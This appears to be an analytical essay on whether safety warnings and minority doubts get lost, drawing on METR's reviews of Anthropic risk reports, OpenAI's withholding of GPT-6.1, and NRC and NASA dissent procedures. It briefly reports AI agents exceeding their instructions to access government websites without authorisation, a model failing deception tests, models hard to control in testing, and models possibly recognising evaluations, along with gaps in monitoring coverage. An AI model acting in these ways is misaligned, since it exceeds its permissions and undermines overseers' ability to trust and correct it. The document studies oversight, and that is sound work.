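The precision of the warning is hard to separate from the existence of a test. The researchers in 2026 could make a precise complaint because someone had already written tests for the behaviour, whereas the testers in 2025 had only their impressions. OpenAI's response to a vague warning about a model that passed every relevant test would be more informative. GPT-6.1 failed tests, so withholding it fits OpenAI's promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but doesn't show whether the company would keep its promise about qualitative signals.

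The harm from waiting doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update in 2025 but held back GPT-6.1 in 2026. Waiting would probably have done the company little harm in 2025, when it thought of the update as a subtle change. It had more to lose in 2026, when it announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference and, Jackson reports, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

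OpenAI's risks from a bad release had also changed. It could replace a sycophantic chatbot in about a day, though this didn't help anyone who had already followed the chatbot's advice. Restoring an older model can't undo a break-in at another organisation. NPR reports that by September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its president was due at a White House event on AI the next day. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model that scored worse on that same problem.

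The wait was also short. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, seven weeks after it announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1. The company could not have been sure in September that the next model would come so soon, but a developer that produces new models every couple of months has less to lose by skipping one than NASA's managers thought they had to lose from a possible wait until April.

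Two cases can't show how often AI companies overrule their testers, or whether precise warnings usually succeed. Like the accidents, both became public because something unusual happened. OpenAI also had 17 months to learn from the first decision before it made the second.

### Anonymous staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees may know of other cases. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) summarises a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026 and based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, staff at both companies were clashing with executives over unreleased models far more powerful than anything available to the public, some of which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Many of the sources accused executives of being "out of touch" with safety and putting profit first. Some staff wanted training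 to stop completely, while others thought the companies could keep the models under control.

Farrell quotes no reply to these accusations from either company, but contrasts them with the public warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for developers to pace their work on the most advanced models. OpenAI's public position in September, as Jain told the press, was that it had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Neither statement addresses the staff's accusations, because staff could agree with both and still think that their executives were failing to act on them.

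More than two dozen sources are good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies. They are weaker evidence of how many employees share the worry, because alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. A survey of all the relevant staff, like those Anthropic has used in its own assessments, would show this better. The sources are probably most reliable on what they saw themselves, such as a model that testers struggled to control. The claim that executives put profit first is about motive, and a researcher who saw an executive reject a warning may not know what else the executive had to consider.

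Anonymity also makes particular claims hard to check. If a source won't identify the model or the date, outsiders can't look up the test log and the company can't easily rebut the charge. Sources may have no safe way to speak openly, though, depending on how well the law protects staff who do.

Farrell's summary gives no example of a company releasing a model after its testers advised against it. The dispute is mostly about whether to keep training models that the public doesn't have yet. The GPT-4o update is the clearer case of a release despite testers' doubts, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any tester asking the company to stop.

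## Do AI risk reports lose minority answers and doubts?

A staff survey can show how widely a worry is shared, if every answer reaches the people who read the results. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff to help decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior researcher. METR later saw the questions and corresponded with the company about the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished that April, gives enough detail to trace a few minority answers from the questionnaire to the published risk report.

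### Why 16 answers mattered so much

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), under a system in which each higher level required stricter protections. A model that was good enough at AI research and development (R&D) would have needed ASL-4. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule that out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. According to the model's system card, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the staff survey and on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks.

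In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's use of a survey, but he agreed that the company could release the model at ASL-3 and said every other company's system was worse. OpenAI had done the reverse with GPT-4o in 2025, when it let good scores outweigh its testers' impressions. Two decisions at different companies don't make a pattern, but a developer that trusts scores when they are reassuring and impressions when they aren't will nearly always find a reason to release.

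Anthropic did not treat the survey as firm ground either. That was why it also wrote the separate sabotage risk report on the model.

In its February risk report, Anthropic nevertheless relied on the survey to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any field was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, so the model could not automate AI research. It treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for other fields. In the summary table, Anthropic rated this risk "Very low" without qualification, but it qualified its ratings of the other three risks with phrases such as "but not negligible" and "but with substantial uncertainty".

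### From five higher answers to none

Sixteen employees took part. The question METR considered most important was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months. Respondents were asked to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

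Eleven people chose it, and the other five gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported in the system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had on reflection become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. In the risk report, it wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

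That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different".

| | Higher-risk answer | "Unlikely" | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After messages to the five | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| As summarised in the risk report | 0 | 16 | 0 |

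This person answered a different question and did not answer "unlikely", although Anthropic may well have been right about what they meant. An accurate summary would have reported 15 answers and one missing answer. METR suggested similar wording.

Four employees changed or clarified their answers after someone asked what they meant, so their views were not necessarily suppressed. The fifth answer is a small but clear case of suppression, because it implied more risk and stopped being counted before anyone had established what its author thought about the actual question. It's less clear whom this misled. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may have seen the individual answers. The public could learn from the system card that five people had first answered differently, but not that one of them never directly answered the question.

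### Following up with only five people

METR thought that selective follow-up could make the results look safer than they were, because an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It classed the problem as minor and found no reason to expect that Anthropic's messages had applied strong pressure, although it had seen only summaries of them.

The follow-up resembles the earlier example, where a team reran only the tests that raised a concern. If five people could misread the question as easier than it was, some of the other eleven could have misread it as harder, perhaps by forgetting that they were allowed to assume better tools, but nobody checked whether they had.

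This probably didn't hide a large group of employees who thought the replacement likely. Suppose each such employee had a one in four chance of misreading the question and choosing "unlikely". The chance that all of them did so would be 1 in 16 for two employees and 1 in 256 for four.

The answers that changed "upon reflection" are more worrying, because Anthropic prompted only the five to reflect. Some of the eleven might have moved in the other direction if asked to reconsider. Sending the same neutral question to all 16 would have taken eleven more messages and removed most of this doubt.

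METR also criticised how Anthropic presented the survey. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by telling staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". METR did not object to mentioning the purpose, but suspected that doing so would make some people more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents saw what the company expected before they answered.

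Nearly a third of the respondents gave a higher answer, so the framing can't have been overwhelming, but it may still have influenced one or two of the others. In the mock-trial experiments, people read evidence differently once they knew which conclusion they had to defend, and Anthropic's staff knew which answer would allow the model to be released at ASL-3.

### What "under 50%" can hide

The lowest answer option was a more serious problem than the messages or the title, because an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. Even if all 15 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have written that none of them believed the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance is not very low.

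The form had no place to record this kind of doubt, so it was lost before anyone started writing, and even the most careful author could not have restored it. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

Better options would not help much if people are poor judges of what AI can do. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had made it doubt that staff could give well-calibrated answers, especially about the most that a model they had hardly used could do with better tools. The wording of a question can also change the result a lot. In a survey that METR (2026) described in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Errors like these weaken the survey of Anthropic's staff as evidence,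 but they could just as easily have made the staff too worried as too relaxed.

### METR's verdict on the February report

METR graded each of its objections by how much it affected the report's conclusion. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A "significant" one cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the conclusion, and a "critical" one would probably have overturned it.

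| METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as "unlikely" | Significant |
| The lowest option covered everything below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effects on their work badly | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
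| Anthropic followed up only the higher answers | Minor |
| The title and framing invited low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The report left out that the assumed scaffolding improvements were "modest" | Minor |

METR found no critical problems and agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low, but it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Its agreement depended on outside evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

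So the grades are more lenient than they would have been if based only on the report's reasoning. METR noted that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic had not then supplied enough. In February, Anthropic's executives did not have evidence from months of public use. Later evidence supported their conclusion, but the argument they published for it was weak.

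Anthropic may have had better reasons than it published. It sent METR details of how staff used the model, results from a general index of AI capabilities, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR found that this material was meaningful further evidence of low risk. Anthropic left it out of the report even though it would have strengthened the case for safety, which suggests that haste or poor drafting explains some of the report's gaps better than a wish to hide bad news.

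A hurried reader could miss a minority finding in METR's own review. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, much as METR (2026) had done in March with the sabotage report. In the summary of the updated version, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR explains in a footnote that this assumes a correction about the missing answer, and it moved the objection itself to an appendix. To guard against misunderstanding, METR published both versions, listed the differences and recommended the original on the page introducing them. A correction still shouldn't erase the record of the mistake, because readers need the first version to judge how reliable an author is.

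### Stronger wording in the summary

Some of the loss in the February report came from wording. In the R&D passage that METR quoted, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research. In the summary table at the front, it wrote that the model was "far from" that point. "Far from" rules out the possibility that the model was fairly close, which the R&D passage left open. Lack of space can't be the reason for the change, since "not close to" would have fitted in the same cell.

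The August report has a more consequential example. By then, Anthropic had turned to the question METR raised in April, whether AI was speeding up research without fully automating it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public answer that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same answer in August.

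METR had access to the private version of the report. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

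The public sentence is true of the central estimate, but it leaves out the uncertainty. Suppose the estimate was 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true factor was above 2 would then be about 37%. If we lower the best guess to 1.8 because Anthropic suspected the estimate was too high, the chance is still about 25%. Few people who read "not yet" would guess that the company's own figures implied such a large chance that the factor was already above 2.

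### Rounding and commercial secrets

Rounding may reasonably explain part of this. A public summary has to be shorter than the analysis behind it, and an author who has a central estimate below 2 and suspects it is too high could write "not yet by a factor of 2" in good faith. The February wording also became firmer in the summary, so drafting habits could explain both changes. However, unbiased rounding should sometimes make the risk sound greater, and "roughly two" would have been just as short and closer to 1.97.

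Commercial secrecy could also have played a part. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended redactions to a later METR assessment. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold training metrics, but a much weaker reason to leave out that the speed-up might exceed 2, since that would not teach a competitor any technique.

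The company's other public statements don't fit well with a general wish to play down acceleration. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.

The caveat was in the private report, which goes to the executives and at least 200 employees, so it wasn't suppressed in the way the missing survey answer may have been. But it didn't reach outside researchers, officials or others trying to judge how fast AI was progressing, some of whom could have used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

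### Had the models already crossed the threshold?

The difference between "below 2" and "roughly 2" matters because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In November, METR found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR agreed that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, so it disagreed only about whether they should have triggered the warning.

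On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of research inside the company. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The team's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the scores about as well.

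This does not prove the August statement wrong, because Anthropic had estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR compared the pace of improvement in October with an earlier pace. Other things, such as hiring, can also raise that pace. METR estimated that AI supplied roughly 80% of the increase, a figure it described as subjective. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. This comparison is rough, because AI was already helping with research during the earlier period, but the result is close to Anthropic's private estimate and supports METR's view that "roughly two" was the better description.

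METR was as cautious about alarming staff answers as it had been about reassuring ones. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also showed its internal disagreement by attributing its estimate to most of the team and giving a wide range. Anthropic could have included a similar short sentence about the February survey, such as "most respondents thought it unlikely, and one did not directly answer".

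In METR's public assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much weight METR gave each item. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's summary had already made the acceleration in its AI development sound smaller. AP (2026) then made it sound more certain by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate was limited to well-specified tasks.

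Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's formal review. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to anything it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, the threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

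Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, but not that its July models had crossed it. These positions are compatible, but the filing makes the August wording harder to defend. If expected progress already counted in August, the assessment depended on where the speed-up was heading. A company with a private estimate just below 2 and quickly improving models had good reason to expect the speed-up to pass 2 soon. Anthropic could reply that it learned a lot between August and November, from newer models and perhaps from METR. That would be a fair reply, and dated estimates from both months would show whether it is right.

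### What Anthropic disclosed against itself

The August report also includes much that Anthropic would have found easier to leave out. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment after a series of cyber incidents, all in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the activity. It also disclosed a long gap in one of its safeguards, and admitted that its monitoring did not cover everything its models did as agents and that there were simple ways to switch it off. Anthropic omitted the exact weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

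These admissions are strong evidence that people who write risk reports don't simply discard whatever is inconvenient, but weaker evidence about how they treat doubts. An incident leaves logs and witnesses, so a company that conceals one risks somebody else revealing it. The missing evidence was one employee's unresolved answer in February and a sentence about what was plausible in August, and leaving out either did not require anyone to hide an event. Hawkins distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from reasons to think its support is weak. In these documents, Anthropic reported the first kind more reliably than the second.

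A report can also include an objection in full without changing its conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approved of some features of the August report, such as its separate estimates of the risk from Anthropic's models alone and the risk if every developer behaved the same way. But he complained that at several points Anthropic essentially concedes versions of his objections and then "doesn't alter its conclusions".

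It can be reasonable to concede a point without changing a conclusion. METR listed five significant problems with the February report and still agreed that the risk was very low, but it named the outside evidence that made up for those problems, so a reader who distrusts that evidence knows where to disagree. Anthropic did less to name such evidence in February. It wrote that it expected judgements like the staff survey to become "substantially more ambiguous", yet gave the risk that depended on the survey its only unqualified rating.

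Readers therefore have to check Mowshowitz's complaint one concession at a time. In August, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A reader would need to know how much higher the misalignment rating would be in that case, or why it would stay the same.

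## Do formal channels for dissent work?

A dissent channel is a formal procedure through which staff can record disagreement with a decision and have it answered. Staff can use it to raise doubts that don't fit in a survey form or summary table. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and NASA have run such channels for years. AI companies have newer ones, mostly for a different purpose.

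### Objecting to a decision at the nuclear regulator

NRC staff who disagree with a technical decision should first talk to their supervisors. If that fails, they have two formal procedures. The first, non-concurrence, is for drafts. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* explains that an employee with a role in creating or reviewing a document can refuse to agree to it and say why. The managers responsible for the document then consider the objection while they can still change the text. The second, a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), is for objecting to a position the agency has already adopted in a signed document. Someone whose non-concurrence fails can raise the same objection as a DPO.

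A directive from the NRC (2023) sets a target for each step of a DPO.

| Step | Who acts | Target (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The manager of the dissent programme | 10 |
| "Rapid resolution", an attempt at informal agreement | The programme manager, the dissenter and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same people and the head of enforcement | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel, normally three experts | 75 |
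| Decision | The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy | 30 |

The time targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months. The dissenter can suggest panel members, and the panel should include one of them. The panel's chair normally comes from another office and can't be the dissenter's boss. Before starting, the panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the dissenter, and it should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. These rules protect well against the panel answering an easier question than the one the dissenter asked.

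But the panel only advises. A senior manager decides, usually the one whose office took the disputed position. An employee who loses can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Neither has to appoint a new panel, and their decision is final. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal.

When a case closes, the agency posts it on an internal website and keeps the file for 30 years. The file contains the objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The dissenter can ask the agency to make the file public, but managers decide whether to release it and what to redact.

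### An earthquake objection at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, took one objection through both procedures. In 2011 the plant's operator, PG&E, reported on nearby faults, including one discovered only in 2008. Peck argued that these faults could shake the reactors harder than the earthquake used for their safe-shutdown standard, so the reactors should shut down until PG&E had dealt with the problem under its licence. PG&E and the NRC relied on an earlier analysis that had found the plant could survive a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. Peck thought this analysis did not meet the standard because it used more lenient assumptions.

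Peck's non-concurrence in 2012 failed, and he filed a DPO in July 2013. The panel sided with the agency, and the head of the NRC's reactor office upheld its position in May 2014. Peck appealed. The Associated Press, which had obtained his objection, reported on it in August. The executive director for operations rejected the appeal in September, about 14 months after the filing, and the NRC released the case file that same month.

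Peck lost, but the NRC did not suppress his objection, because people outside the original dispute examined it and the agency gave written reasons for rejecting it. Seismologists can read those reasons and dispute them. The weakness of the process was that the reactors kept running for the more than a year the agency took to answer, so the public would have carried the risk during that time if Peck had been right.

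Other cases have also been slow. NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) documents an objection to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris would block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe break. The case dates from 2008, was still under appeal in July 2009, and became public in June 2010.

### Faster answers since March 2026

The NRC has now shortened its target times for handling dissents. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. Its target for DPOs was 135 days, which it did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21. In two trial runs, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days.

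The agency had legal and practical reasons. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress told it to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also recommended scaling responses this way. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant" and that the agency didn't want to spend years on them.

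Some of the changes seem to have no downside. Staff assigned to a dissent will work only on that, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. A faster answer can also arrive before the decision takes effect. Speed would matter even more for AI models. OpenAI followed the withheld GPT-6.1 with a new model about seven weeks later, so a six-month procedure would usually end after the model in question was obsolete, but a three-week one might finish in time.

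The riskier change is a screening tool that ranks each dissent by its safety significance when it arrives, so that the agency can put more effort into the serious ones. But dissenters and managers often disagree about how significant a problem is. Before Challenger, the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and a screener who accepted that view would have ranked an objection about O-rings low. Dissenters already rate the significance of their own issue on the DPO form, so the agency could check its tool by publishing how often the tool's rating differs from the dissenter's and what happened in those cases.

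The 21-day limit may also be too short for hard cases. Under the 2023 directive, the panel had 75 business days just to write its report, more than three times the current limit for the whole process. Two quick trials of non-concurrence don't show that a panel could have assessed the earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon in a few weeks.

### What the NRC knows about its own channels

King estimated that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. This could mean that informal discussion settles nearly everything or that people with doubts keep quiet, and we can't tell which from the number of filings.

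The NRC (2014) described itself as unique in assessing such programmes and reporting the results to the public. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found the process a valuable tool that managers generally ran as intended, with some room for improvement. The agency has not always been so open. Harrison's (2018) review of both procedures, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, was originally marked "Official Use Only". The NRC also studied reprisals and their "chilling effect" on staff in 2018, and it cites that study as one reason for its 2023 revision.

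The most useful figure would be how often a dissent changes a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a study of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories, but successes may be less well documented than failures. If an NRC manager agrees with the dissenter during rapid resolution, the dissenter withdraws the DPO and the case closes without a panel report or a formal decision. The full case files therefore come from disputes that the agency couldn't settle early. The accident inquiries, by contrast, leave out overruled warnings that turned out to be wrong, because nobody investigates those.

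An agency could partly fill this gap by counting withdrawn cases and recording what changed in each. A full count would also need to include the times a manager fixed a draft because someone mentioned non-concurrence in a meeting, and those are probably impossible to count.

### NASA's second chain of command

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board wanted engineers to be able to resist a programme without depending on it for money.

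*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes NASA's system of technical authority. NASA first tried specially appointed "warrant holders", modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It later moved to an arrangement closer to Goddard's existing one, in which project managers run one reporting chain and engineering and safety staff report through others. There is also a technical authority for health. These chains have their own funding and route for appeals, but they all lead to the NASA administrator.

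NASA's procedure for recorded disagreement goes through these chains. The 2020 revision of NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2023) changed the procedure's name from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent." NASA's older guidance, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, gave team members three choices: agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or file a dissent.

To file a dissent, an engineer first notifies the relevant technical authority. The two sides then write down the specific points they disagree about, and each describes the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them. A manager then decides. If the engineer still disagrees, the dissent goes up to the next level, and it can go as high as the administrator. The technical authority has to guide the dissenter through the process and make sure that the necessary data are collected and the result is documented.

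Formal Dissent addresses several of the problems from the night before Challenger's launch. Roger Boisjoly's objection stopped with managers at his own company and never reached the top officials. Formal Dissent would give an engineer inside NASA a route around such managers and a helper senior enough to use it.

This process would have helped less with Boisjoly's lack of data. Hyde and colleagues call it "data-driven" and expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. That filters out grumbling, but it also puts much of the burden of proof on the person who doubts that a system is safe. The OpenAI testers who thought a model felt slightly off would have struggled to file a dissent.

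Hyde and colleagues also want to prevent what they call "churn", in which an argument drags on because nobody has filed a dissent to force a decision, or because someone keeps threatening to file one. Managers have a fair complaint, since a project can't stop for every unresolved doubt, and a deadline for filing would at least bring the doubts into the open. But an engineer who is told to "file or drop it" may drop a doubt that was worth pursuing informally.

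### Starliner, 2024

NASA's system had a difficult test in the summer of 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. It was able to dock after four of them started working again. Boeing and NASA then spent weeks arguing about whether the two astronauts should come home in it. NASA decided against it, so Starliner returned empty in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

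NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025), wrote approvingly that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice in the process" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove it was unsafe.

A year later, NASA released the report of an independent investigation, which gave a very different account. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes their finding that technical authorities and other groups outside the programme "felt their input was undervalued or ignored". People thought the leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and this produced "organizational silence". One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?"

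The investigators also reported that some managers at NASA and Boeing presented data so optimistically that some interviewees took it for lobbying. One person compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The investigators traced part of the problem to the programme's goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts. Isaacman (2026), NASA's new administrator, concluded in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

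These accounts contradict each other on who had to prove what, though both groups of observers were reasonably well placed. Members of the advisory panel sat in on flight readiness reviews, but people who have gone quiet in a meeting look much like people who agree. Interviewers can ask them about it afterwards, so the interviews are better evidence on whether staff felt able to object. We can't tell from them how common the feeling was, because "some interviewees" could mean five people or 40.

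Isaacman had a motive to criticise decisions made under an earlier administrator, but he can't have shaped the findings much, because the investigators finished in November 2025 and he took office in December (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

The system eventually produced a cautious decision. The investigators found that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final choice, so pressure from outside the programme seems to have had some effect. Unlike the managers who launched Challenger, NASA's managers this time also had an easy alternative, because another capsule could bring the astronauts home.

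The doubters were right that nobody understood Starliner's propulsion system well enough, but it was partly luck that a failure supported their case. A thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, and The Space Review quotes the investigators' finding that losing one more would have killed a crew. Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members thought the failure confirmed the decision to return Starliner without its crew, and people often say the return proved the doubters right. But the thrusters people had argued about all summer were a different set, and they got Starliner home.

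### Nothing yet to dissent from

NASA's Formal Dissent process had a weakness in August 2024. When rumours spread that engineers had filed formal dissents, officials replied that there was no consensus yet about what to do, and so nothing to dissent from. The Space Review, which reported this at the time, also reported that officials later called the final decision unanimous.

Their reply was correct under the rules, since Hyde and colleagues list a decision as a condition for Formal Dissent. But leaders can push a group towards a conclusion for weeks without deciding anything. The mission team's meetings had no published agendas, and people felt they had to attend every one in case it settled the crew's return. An engineer who objected to the direction the meetings were taking had no decision to file a Formal Dissent against. The NRC's non-concurrence procedure is better in this respect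 because it applies to drafts.

The earlier decisions about Starliner's thrusters may have mattered more. Thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed flights. Isaacman wrote that the inquiries often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could overheat beyond their tested limits. The investigators found that this mischaracterised how severe the risk was. This is suppression as defined earlier, because everyone could see the failures but nobody had properly addressed what they implied.

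Schedules made it harder to pause and ask questions. Over the five years before the launch, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. An engineer who objects that close to a planned launch always seems to be objecting at the last minute.

NASA also had a way to get an independent review without anyone having to dissent. Its rules class a loss of control in flight, or damage above $2 million, as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, which requires an independent investigation. Starliner met both criteria, and the cost was about 100 times the threshold. NASA did not declare a mishap until February 2026, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme at first investigated itself. Automatic criteria are useful because they don't depend on an employee being brave enough to dissent, but a manager still has to apply them.

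The investigators made 61 recommendations, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). That same month, NASA announced that its safety panel still counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

### What staff at AI companies can report

The Project On Government Oversight distinguishes channels that inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that investigate it and reach a conclusion. It found the investigative kind mostly at agencies where disagreements are technical, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rules for AI companies are more like the kind that informs leaders, and they were written mainly to protect people who report wrongdoing or danger.

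California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most computationally demanding models. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter.

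The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, reminding staff every year of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about such risks. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law.

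Some AI companies have promised their staff ways to raise concerns. In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which lets staff report misconduct and safety concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. Earlier that year it emerged that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped that term. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy.

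### Reporting a violation and getting an answer

The tester in the invented safety case thought two weeks was too short to find out what the model could do. The tester has not seen a crime, and a short test may be far from a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 would probably help only if the company had broken a rule. For example, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the tester could report a violation if the company had promised four weeks of testing in its framework. If the company had promised nothing about the length of tests, it could legally release the model on Friday without answering the tester.

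A colleague who discovers that the author deliberately left out the fortieth network is in a stronger position, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the omission might itself be a violation.

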